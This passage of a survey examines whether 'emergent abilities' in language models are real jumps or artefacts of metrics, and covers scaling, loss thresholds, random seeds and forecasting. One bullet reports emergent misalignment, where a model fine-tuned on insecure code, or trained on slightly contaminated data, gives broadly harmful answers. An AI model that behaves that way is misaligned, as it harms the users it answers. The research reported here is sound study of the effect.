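It is also unclear how sudden the gain was. Most of it came between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI tested no model between those sizes. Accuracy could have risen steadily over this thirteenfold increase or jumped somewhere within it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes more generally that a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump when researchers have only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

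Later small models were much better at addition. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters solved between 98.5% and 100% of simple addition problems without special training in arithmetic. The comparison with GPT-3 is rough because OpenAI had used different problems, but it suggests that the threshold in GPT-3 reflected how developers trained models in 2020 more than how many parameters addition requires.

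### Four claims in one definition

Wei and colleagues make four separate claims about emergent abilities: small models lack the ability, it appears sharply, nobody could have extrapolated it from the smaller models, and the larger models differ from the smaller ones in kind. Three-digit addition is a good example partly because it seems to fit all four, but some of the claims can be true of an ability when others are false.

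The ability to solve anagrams was essentially absent in the smallest model and grew without a sharp jump. The smallest model solved one anagram in 200 and the largest about one in seven, but accuracy never tripled from one size to the next. The one-sentence definition covers this case, although the graph looks nothing like a phase transition. Accuracy on two-digit addition did jump sharply, from 11.9% to 55.5% when the number of parameters roughly doubled, but the ability was not absent before the jump, since the smaller of those two models could already solve about one problem in eight.

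Simple extrapolation from two smaller models would have greatly underestimated the largest model's accuracy in three-digit addition. Suppose someone in 2020 had seen only the results for the smallest model and the one with 6.7 billion parameters. If they had assumed that accuracy rises by the same number of percentage points each time the model becomes ten times larger, they would have predicted 1.5% for the largest model. A power law through the same two points gives 3.9%, but the actual figure was 80.4%.

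But the straight-line method also fails for the trivia questions, where there was no sudden gain. It predicts 88%, but the model scored 71.2% because progress had slowed. A sharp gain can also be predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* reports that its method could often forecast where a steep rise would occur, using only models that scored slightly above chance.

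Wei and colleagues write that emergent abilities are absent from smaller models and "thus" cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating from them. This follows only if the forecaster extrapolates the same score used to judge that the ability is absent. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling while the scores were still near chance. The loss therefore gave some evidence of progress in small models, although they could not use it to predict when the scores would rise.

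Their claim of unpredictability is also mostly retrospective, because they do not compare the results with forecasts recorded beforehand. The nearest thing to such a forecast concerns Word in Context, a task that GPT-3 failed. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM later succeeded by being larger, without the proposed design change. This is better evidence of surprise than a graph drawn afterwards, though it is a single case.

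The claim that larger models differ in kind from smaller ones is the hardest to test. In one set of Google models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. Despite this sharp rise, the larger model may not be doing anything different from the smaller one.

In contrast, steady gains on trivia questions took GPT-3 past the previous record of 68%, set by a model trained specifically for such questions. Wei and colleagues say that results like this led researchers to give many tasks to a single model instead of building one model per task. They describe this shift as a qualitative change, even though the gains behind it were smooth and predictable.

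### Earlier and parallel statements

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described the same contrast four months before Wei and colleagues did. Developers can predict a model's overall loss from its scale, but they cannot predict its specific abilities. The paper's examples included three-digit addition, the Google programs, and Gopher's results on MMLU. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered fewer than 30% of the MMLU questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, while the version with 280 billion answered 60% correctly.

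Any one task counts for little in the overall loss, so Ganguli and colleagues compare specific abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. The comparison shows how the loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear abruptly, but it doesn't explain why an ability stays near zero for so long and then rises. Ganguli and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

Researchers also describe a kind of surprise that doesn't involve comparing models of different sizes. People can type anything into a language model, so its developers may not discover an ability until someone happens to ask for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that they could get it to discuss any topic, which it had been able to do all along.

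BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Its 2022 paper proposed two measures of how performance changes with model scale. "Linearity" is high when performance improves steadily, and "breakthroughness" is high when it improves suddenly.

In their survey, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe a score of this kind that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later applied to BIG-bench. It divides the total gain by the typical gain:

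score = (highest result − lowest result) / (median change between neighbouring model sizes)

With eight models, a perfectly steady improvement scores 7, because the total gain is seven equal steps. For the GPT-3 results above, the formula gives 6.9 for trivia, 16 for anagrams, 33 for two-digit addition and 321 for three-digit addition. This is the order a reader of the table would expect.

The score depends heavily on which models researchers include. If OpenAI had tested only its four largest models, the score for three-digit addition would be about 11 instead of 321. The original score is high mostly because of the long flat stretch at the beginning, where the typical change is only a quarter of a percentage point. Schaeffer and colleagues counted only results scoring above 100 as emergent. Berti and colleagues consider this too strict and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify,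 which would include two-digit addition.

Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, also from 2022, takes its title from Anderson's article. Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt's writing. They define it as a qualitative change in behaviour that results from a change in quantity. This definition still requires a difference in kind, but it no longer requires surprise. Water changes qualitatively when it freezes, for example, but it does so at a predictable temperature. An ability could be emergent in this sense even if developers knew in advance which model would acquire it.

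### Other uses of the word

Several other meanings are in use, and most of them involve no comparison between small and large models.

- **Abilities that nobody trained for.** Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, list numerical understanding, legal reasoning and analogies among the abilities that researchers have called emergent for this reason. On 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2%, compared with an average of 57% among applicants. The smallest version already scored 30.5%, well above the 20% expected from guessing, so this ability was not absent from small models.
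- **In-context learning**, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Life*, mention it as an emergent capability. When GPT-3 had to restore words such as "lyinevitab" ("inevitably"), it succeeded 3.7% of the time without examples and 37.9% of the time with 100 of them. Lu and colleagues, whose experiments Berti and colleagues summarise, tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, they found emergent abilities in only two tasks, and concluded that most of the reported abilities depend on in-context learning.
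- **Internal world models**, which are representations of the situation that a text describes. For example, a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello formed a representation of the board.
- **Emergent misalignment.** In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model further on computer code with undisclosed security flaws. It then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to Berti and colleagues, later work showed that narrow training of this kind, or even slight contamination of the training data, can cause broad misalignment. The comparison here is between one model before and after additional training. The surprising part is how far the effect spreads.
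- **Collective behaviour.** Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, study groups of language models that have lasting memory, use tools and can act without a prompt. Such groups can develop shared norms, which a model on its own cannot do. Najarro and colleagues propose them as a fourth branch of artificial life, alongside soft, hard and wet.

Collective behaviour among language models comes closest to the older idea of emergence, because studying it means comparing a whole with its parts. Najarro and colleagues liken the models to cells in an organism and regard a single model as a static product of engineering that shows hardly any of the emergent properties associated with life. But unlike simulated birds, language models are trained on a great deal of text about how groups behave, so a norm they settle on may come from their training rather than from their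 interaction. Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that norm formation in such groups rests on what the models learned in training.

The definition by Wei and colleagues is probably the most common. In their survey, Berti and colleagues call it the most used in the academic literature and associate the use of "emergent" for in-context learning with the media. Krakauer and colleagues report that most of the roughly 100 papers in that survey equate emergence with a sudden gain in ability. However, Berti and colleagues selected papers for their main chapter by searching for "emergent abilities", a phrase Wei and colleagues had used in their title. Such a search is bound to favour Wei and colleagues' definition and can easily miss papers on emergent misalignment or collective behaviour.

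### Two meanings of "scale"

Gershenson and Wei et al. both define emergence through scale, but Gershenson compares two descriptions of one system, while Wei et al. compare two systems of different sizes, such as the GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

McKenzie uses "scale" to mean both the size of a system and the level at which it is described. A scale can be the number of parts in a system, or a length, time or energy, and differences in scale lead to levels that each have their own concepts and laws. In physics the two meanings often go together, because a description such as "liquid" becomes useful only once there are many molecules, so it is easy to move from one meaning to the other. Wei and colleagues trace their general definition of emergence back to Anderson, who compared molecules of increasing size but drew a conclusion about levels of description.

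Developers usually train each language model separately from random starting values, so a larger model is not a smaller one with more parts added, and a parameter in one has no counterpart in the other. Researchers can also measure size in more than one way. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but DeepMind used a similar amount of computation to train both, and both did well on MMLU. The ability appears at 280 billion parameters in Gopher's family and 70 billion in Chinchilla's, but at about the same amount of computation in both. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend treating emergence as depending on several related quantities, including how well a model predicts ordinary text.

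An ability can be emergent by either kind of comparison without being emergent by the other. GPT-3's ability to answer trivia questions is emergent in Gershenson's sense at every size, as any ability of a network is, but not in Wei and colleagues' sense, because it improved steadily. A printed table of sums is the opposite case. A table for all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, and one for all pairs below 1,000 has a million. Only the larger table includes three-digit addition, which satisfies the one-sentence definition. The ability is not emergent in Gershenson's sense, because each answer is a single entry and a description of the whole table adds nothing to a description of its entries.

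## Whether the jumps in ability are real or produced by the measure

A benchmark score can rise suddenly because the models change suddenly or because of how researchers mark the answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the marking explains many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They argued that steadily improving models could have produced the published scores, which they did not dispute.

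### How a steady gain can look sudden

Schaeffer and colleagues start from scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the correct answer follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss falls as N grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token. This means that p = e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly towards 1. Exact match counts an answer only if all of its L tokens are right. If mistakes at different positions are independent, the expected score is roughly p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

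| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact match (p¹⁰) | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 0.3 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, exact match gains less than three percentage points, but when p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, it gains 32. The number of wrong tokens falls by two in both cases. This number approximates what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On a graph of exact match, the ability seems to appear between 0.7 and 0.9, although nothing unusual happens to the model in that range.

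Multiple-choice questions usually have short answers, so jumps in scores on them need a different explanation. BIG-bench gives a model one point if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and four successively larger models give the right one a probability of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Their marks are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right one, improves gradually, falling from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says more generally that a benchmark that reports only whether a continuous score exceeds a threshold can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump.

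A threshold on each question isn't enough, however, to make the total score jump. If questions differ in difficulty, models will pass the threshold on some at much smaller sizes than on others, and the benchmark average will rise gradually. The average rises suddenly only if models begin to pass the threshold on many questions at about the same size.

Schaeffer and colleagues also blame small test sets. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has about an 82% chance of getting none right in a test of 200 questions. The graph then shows zero, as it would for a model that could not do the task at all. A researcher would need about 10,000 questions to expect ten correct answers from this model. A flat line at zero can therefore hide a large relative improvement, such as a rise from one correct answer in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Developers also train few very large models, so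 the graph has few points in the region where the score rises.

### Arithmetic

The first test used the GPT-3 models publicly available from OpenAI in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues showed the models two solved problems and then asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula p^L implies.

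Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance measures arithmetic badly, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 differs in only one digit but is wrong by 7,000. This is a good reason not to measure arithmetic skill with it, but Schaeffer and colleagues needed only to show that outputs get closer to the right string of digits as models grow, and edit distance is reasonable for that purpose. Berti and colleagues also object that the graph of the larger test uses a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. A logarithmic axis is appropriate for testing whether accuracy follows p^L, but it does not make the rise any smaller for someone who needs correct answers.

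A bigger problem is that four models are too few to show whether the improvement was smooth. None of them had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's own results for three-digit addition, which include a model with 13 billion, allow a rough check. If an answer has three digits and mistakes are independent, the cube root of the exact-match score is the accuracy per digit:

| Parameters | Exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
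|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

The implied accuracy per digit rises by ten points while the number of parameters grows more than fiftyfold, then by 23 points when the number of parameters roughly doubles. About half of the sums have four digits rather than three, but taking the fourth root gives the same bend. So the formula makes the curve less steep but not smooth. Either accuracy per digit really did start to rise faster, or mistakes in different digits are not independent. When adding numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that independence is false and use it as an approximation.

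### BIG-bench and computer vision

Other models with supposedly emergent abilities were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results. They reasoned that a real jump should appear under every sensible metric, but one produced by the scoring should appear only under certain metrics. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's contributors preferred, at most five showed any sudden gains. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on a list that Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade.

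The importance of this concentration depends on how often contributors used each metric. If most of the results came from those two metrics, most of the jumps would too, even if the scoring did not cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues add that BIG-bench has more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten families of models. With tens of thousands of combinations, some will show a sudden rise by chance.

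They also took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models improved suddenly under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues note that this test covered only three tasks, and that on one of them, about Swahili proverbs, the models had not jumped under the original metric either.

In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a reconstruction as successful only if its error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. In another experiment, networks classified handwritten characters with steadily increasing accuracy, but the improvement looked abrupt when a network had to classify every character in a group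 correctly to score a point.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. The evidence for that comes from GPT-3 and BIG-bench and is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and that some might appear abruptly for other reasons. Schaeffer was less careful in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

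### When partial credit is worthless

In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help the user. Schaeffer and colleagues had partly conceded this by writing that the best metric depends on human preferences.

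Wei argues convincingly that the jumps matter, since a calculator that goes from 1% to 80% correct has gone from useless to sometimes useful. But his reply doesn't show that the underlying change was sudden, because the jump could come from each digit gradually becoming more reliable. Wei accepted that another metric improves smoothly for some tasks. He denied that this had yet helped anyone predict the score that matters, but said that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it did.

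The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compared language models to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepted that many of the models' sudden gains are of this kind. But he pointed out that reasoning often requires a long series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin everything that follows. In such cases the task itself requires getting every step right, and choosing a different metric doesn't change that.

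In the athlete analogy, everyone can see that height is the quantity to measure, but researchers may not know which simpler skills make up a complicated task until a model has solved it. If they find a smooth measure afterwards, they can say that the improvement was gradual all along, but that measure would not have warned them in advance. Barak's point shows that the existence of a smooth metric does not mean the ability was predictable. It does not show that such metrics are never available beforehand.

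### Jumps that survive a change of metric

A more direct reply is to find abilities that still appear suddenly under a continuous metric. Wei's post gives the example of converting English words into phonetic symbols. Even the loss on the correct answers, which improves with every small increase in their probability, has a large kink where it departs from its earlier trend. Wei also shows several BIG-bench tasks in which metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match.

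Some of these cases are weaker than the phonetic one, because partial credit does not guarantee a smooth metric. Berti and colleagues mention a sudden gain in translation from French to English, measured by BLEU, which counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words that a translation shares with a reference text. If the count for any of these lengths is zero, the whole score is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a three-word translation identical to the reference therefore scores zero, because it contains no sequence of four words. Their simulations show that BLEU can turn a small change in the error rate into a steep change in the score.

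In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested continuous metrics more systematically. They trained more than 30 language models of the same design on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, so that the models differed mainly in size and in the amount of text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

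Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

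For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability that the model gave to the right option. This is a continuous metric, but it also began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score did fall before then, which might seem to support Schaeffer and colleagues. With four options, however, a model that always gives each option a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75:

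(1 − 0.25)² + 3 · 0.25² = 0.75

On four-option questions, a model that picks an option at random and is always certain of it averages a Brier score of 1.5, because it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. It could halve that score to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning anything. Du and colleagues found that the score did not improve on 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. This result also weakens the LaMDA test, since a smooth decline in the Brier score does not prove that a model is getting better at the task.

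Du and colleagues therefore rebut the claim that a continuous metric always reveals steady progress. Their results give less support to sudden jumps, because performance is flat before the threshold and "gradually climbs" after it. They also drop the idea that emergent abilities depend on model size itself. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, and a small model can reach a low loss if it trains on enough text. When the amount of text is fixed, a threshold in the loss corresponds to a threshold in model size, which would explain the graphs of Wei and colleagues.

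*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small networks that had to recall earlier parts of a sequence. Larger networks acquired the abilities after fewer training examples, but most sizes did so at nearly the same loss. The smallest network was an exception in one test. The threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other language models, because loss depends on the training text and on how software splits it into tokens. Loss also does not always predict ability. Berti and colleagues report experiments by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities on data unlike their training text.

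Gu and colleagues found a sharp transition in the loss itself. They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web pages and tested how well models learned the facts in them. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above a critical share, they began to learn them. Model size had a similar threshold. The loss has no built-in threshold, so the scoring method cannot explain this result. But the facts were artificial and all of one kind, which makes it more likely that a model learns many of them together.

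Sun and Wang reached the opposite conclusion using a much larger collection of models. According to Berti and colleagues, they analysed 1,186 publicly listed models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on another six, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This is useful evidence about models in general, but it does not exclude jumps within a single family. Different families acquire an ability at different sizes, so averaging over many families would smooth out the jumps.

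### The effect of examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues questioned the jumps because most of them disappeared when the prompt contained no solved examples, an objection unrelated to metrics. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. The two tasks on which abilities still emerged were Hindu Knowledge, which a model can do from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which requires knowledge of language but little reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that larger models had become better at picking up a task from examples and had not acquired many separate abilities to reason. They argued that instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

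If this is right, a long list of emergent abilities can be reduced to one general ability plus memory and knowledge of language. The list would be less impressive, but this would not show that the scores rose gradually. Wei and colleagues included examples in the prompt for most of their tasks, and they defined emergence by comparing small and large models under the same conditions. A model that can add only after seeing solved additions still does something that a smaller model with the same prompt cannot.

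Berti and colleagues reply that newer models have made the findings less relevant. Their examples include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 96.4% of the GSM8K problems, and OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of doctorate-level science questions. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only handle tasks that depend on memory and grammar. They are weaker evidence about the effect of scale, because developers trained these systems a great deal more after they had learned to predict text. A proper reply to Lu and colleagues would compare small and large versions of a recent model without examples in the prompt or additional training.

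*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) continued this line of research by comparing instruction-tuned models with their base models. The performance of the two was related, and the study attributes the gains from greater scale to better use of patterns in the training data. This, too, explains what models learn but not how quickly they learn it, so a large model might still begin to use a pattern suddenly.

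### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Nearly all the graphs in this debate show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if researchers trained the same model many times with different random seeds, which determine the initial values of the parameters and the order of the data. Such runs usually end with similar losses, but Zhao and colleagues suspected that the resulting models might differ in ability.

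Suppose that a training run either acquires a skill and scores 90% or fails to and scores 5%, and that the share of runs that succeed rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% across five increasing model sizes. The average score then rises in equal steps, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%. But a developer who trains one model of each size may see scores of 5%, 5%, 90%, 90% and 90%. That jump is real, because the third model has a skill that the second lacks, but it does not mark the size at which the skill becomes possible. Another developer using different random seeds might see the jump one size earlier or later.

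Zhao and colleagues tested this by training small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then giving them 40-digit numbers. They trained networks of each size with 200 random seeds. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs with an accuracy above 20% and the average accuracy of those runs both generally rose gradually.

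To rule out an effect of exact match, the researchers replaced it with the highest loss on any token in each answer. This measure is continuous, but the networks still formed two groups, so the "mirage" explanation does not fully account for the gap between success and failure. Nor does each ability have a fixed threshold, since a model can acquire an ability well below the size at which most runs do.

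Zhao and colleagues also found that networks needed a minimum depth to learn to add the longer numbers. Networks with a single layer never learned, however wide they were. As soon as networks had three layers, some runs were highly successful, though others still failed.

Repeating this with a full-sized language model would be extremely expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. They made 80 such runs for each mixture. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the results were:

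| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Scores on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

Since guessing gives 25%, a score near zero means the model failed to answer in the required format. Most of the split is therefore between runs that learned to choose one of the four options and runs that didn't. Choosing an option is a less impressive skill than knowing the answers. The runs still formed groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the MMLU questions, and a statistical test indicated that the grouping was very unlikely to be due to chance. The runs did not form such groups on the ordinary training loss. Every 1.5-billion-parameter run trained on the 10% mixture scored around 25% or more.

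Averaging over runs does not always smooth the curve. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. Zhao and colleagues added sentences that favoured the structural rule, and average accuracy jumped from near zero to 80% when these sentences reached 10% of the training data. Even at 10%, some runs had learned the structural rule and others the word-order rule.

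These experiments used small networks, or large ones that the researchers had partly reset. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested ordinary language models trained from scratch on text, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. Abilities appeared abruptly, at times that varied randomly between runs. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from the artificial set-up. But the largest model had 410 million parameters, so nobody knows how much luck contributes to the abilities of today's largest models.

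### Evidence from 2026

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) returned to the original question with newer models, looking for progress hidden beneath scores of zero. It used Delphi, a set of language models with between 447 million and 25 billion parameters, trained in the same way with 12 different amounts of computation. On GSM8K, scores barely rose above zero until training computation reached about 10²² operations.

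Van Adrichem and colleagues then gave the models part of a worked solution. In one version, they replaced randomly chosen words with a marker and varied how many words remained visible. With half of the words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%, so ability was measurable in models trained with less than a thousandth of 10²² operations. Every model's accuracy rose smoothly as the hints increased, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. For one forecast, they used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of every token. A curve fitted to small models' scores with this help predicted the largest model's score without hints, which was 25.9%, to within three percentage points.

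This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view that a score of zero can hide a steady trend, using 12 amounts of computation instead of four models. But hints make a problem easier, so the hinted scores don't show that the small models could solve the original problems. The fitted curve also allows the unhinted score to stay completely flat up to an "emergence point", so hidden progress is compatible with a real bend in the score.

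*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, also from 2026, followed language models during training and found that their performance on a special set of tests swung suddenly back and forth. The swings remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Performance on ten common benchmarks was stable, so the choice of test mattered more than the choice of metric.

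Opinion remains divided. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) endorses the view that emergence "largely evaporates" under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that metrics explain some of the reported cases but not all. Part of the disagreement arises because many of the transitions the review mentions occur within one model during training, while Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. If an ability appears at a certain loss, as Du and colleagues found, the two kinds of transition are closely related, but evidence for one does not automatically apply to the other.

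Smooth metrics can also hide sudden gains. If a model acquires thousands of small skills suddenly but at different moments, its overall loss will still fall smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separated the loss by token and by direction of change in the parameters, and found interpretable breakthroughs during periods when the total loss fell gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues start from a smooth scaling law for the loss and assume that accuracy on a particular task is just as smooth, but performance on one task can jump even when the total loss falls smoothly.

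### Which claims the metric argument defeats

The argument is strongest against the claim that small models lack an ability. That claim was false for GPT-3's arithmetic, and a score of zero on a few hundred questions is poor evidence for it on any task. It can still be true of other tasks. Du and colleagues' models gave the correct option on MMLU no more than chance probability until their loss had fallen far enough, and Zhao and colleagues' single-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers.

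A steep rise in exact-match accuracy is no longer enough to show that the models changed sharply. That claim now requires a continuous metric, several models near the supposed jump and preferably several runs of each. The phonetic transcriptions and the invented biographies meet at least the first requirement, so the argument has not ruled out all sharp changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after the large models existed, so the curves do not show that the gains could have been predicted. A flat score does not rule out a forecast from some other quantity, but to refute the claim of unpredictability, someone has to use such a curve to forecast the score of a model they have not yet seen.

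The argument that the measure produces the jumps has little bearing on whether larger models differ in kind from smaller ones. A network could switch to a new method of addition while its accuracy per digit rose smoothly, or keep the same method while its accuracy jumped. No metric that scores only the answers can distinguish these cases.

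## Whether abilities can be predicted before a model is trained

Wei and colleagues' definition combines two properties that can occur separately. A gain is sudden if the score rises steeply over a narrow range of model scale. It is unpredictable if nobody could have forecast it from the evidence that smaller models provide. To see how a sudden gain can be predictable, suppose that every tenfold increase in training computation changes a model's success rate to its square root:

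| Relative computation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 56% |

On a test of 200 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the largest would seem to have acquired a new ability. But a researcher who measured the first three rates precisely could find the rule and use it to calculate the other two. Forecasts can be wrong even when scores rise gradually, as GPT-3's did on trivia questions. A straight-line forecast overestimated the largest model's score.

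An ability that has been correctly forecast may or may not be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because the forecaster generalises from other models rather than deriving the ability from the network's parts.

A model's loss is the easiest thing to forecast, average performance across many tasks is harder, and a specific ability is the hardest. Someone who worries that the next model will be able to write malicious software needs the hardest kind of forecast.

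### Extrapolating success rates

OpenAI forecast both the loss of GPT-4 and one of its abilities. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss on a private collection of code shortly after training began, without using any results from that run. It fitted a scaling law to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate, but shows the result only on a graph and gives no figure for the error.

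The ability was programming, measured with HumanEval, a set of problems in which the model writes a short Python function. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and fitted

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α · C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is the amount of training computation, and α and k are positive constants. With k = 0.30, this formula gives the square-root rule in the table above. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began. It calls the prediction for the third-easiest group very accurate and says that the others did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest problems.

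This is strong evidence that developers can forecast some of a model's abilities from models trained with far less computation. But the formula requires a measurable pass rate, so OpenAI could apply it only to problems that the small models sometimes solved, and it can't predict abilities that small models lack entirely. OpenAI also mentions Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance fell as size increased, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

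Since OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or computation, nobody outside the company could repeat the exercise. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a public attempt with small models. Its method, PassUntil, measures very low success rates. A model answers a problem repeatedly until r answers are correct, where r is usually one or two. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt has an estimated rate of 0.005%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. To limit computation, Hu and colleagues stopped after about 100,000 attempts.

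They then fitted a formula much like OpenAI's, with the number of parameters N in place of computation:

success rate = exp(−c · N^(−α))

Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They forecast each score in two ways, by extrapolating the average success rate and by extrapolating each problem separately. For problems that the small models hardly ever solved, the second method also used the loss on the correct answer.

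| Task | Actual rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
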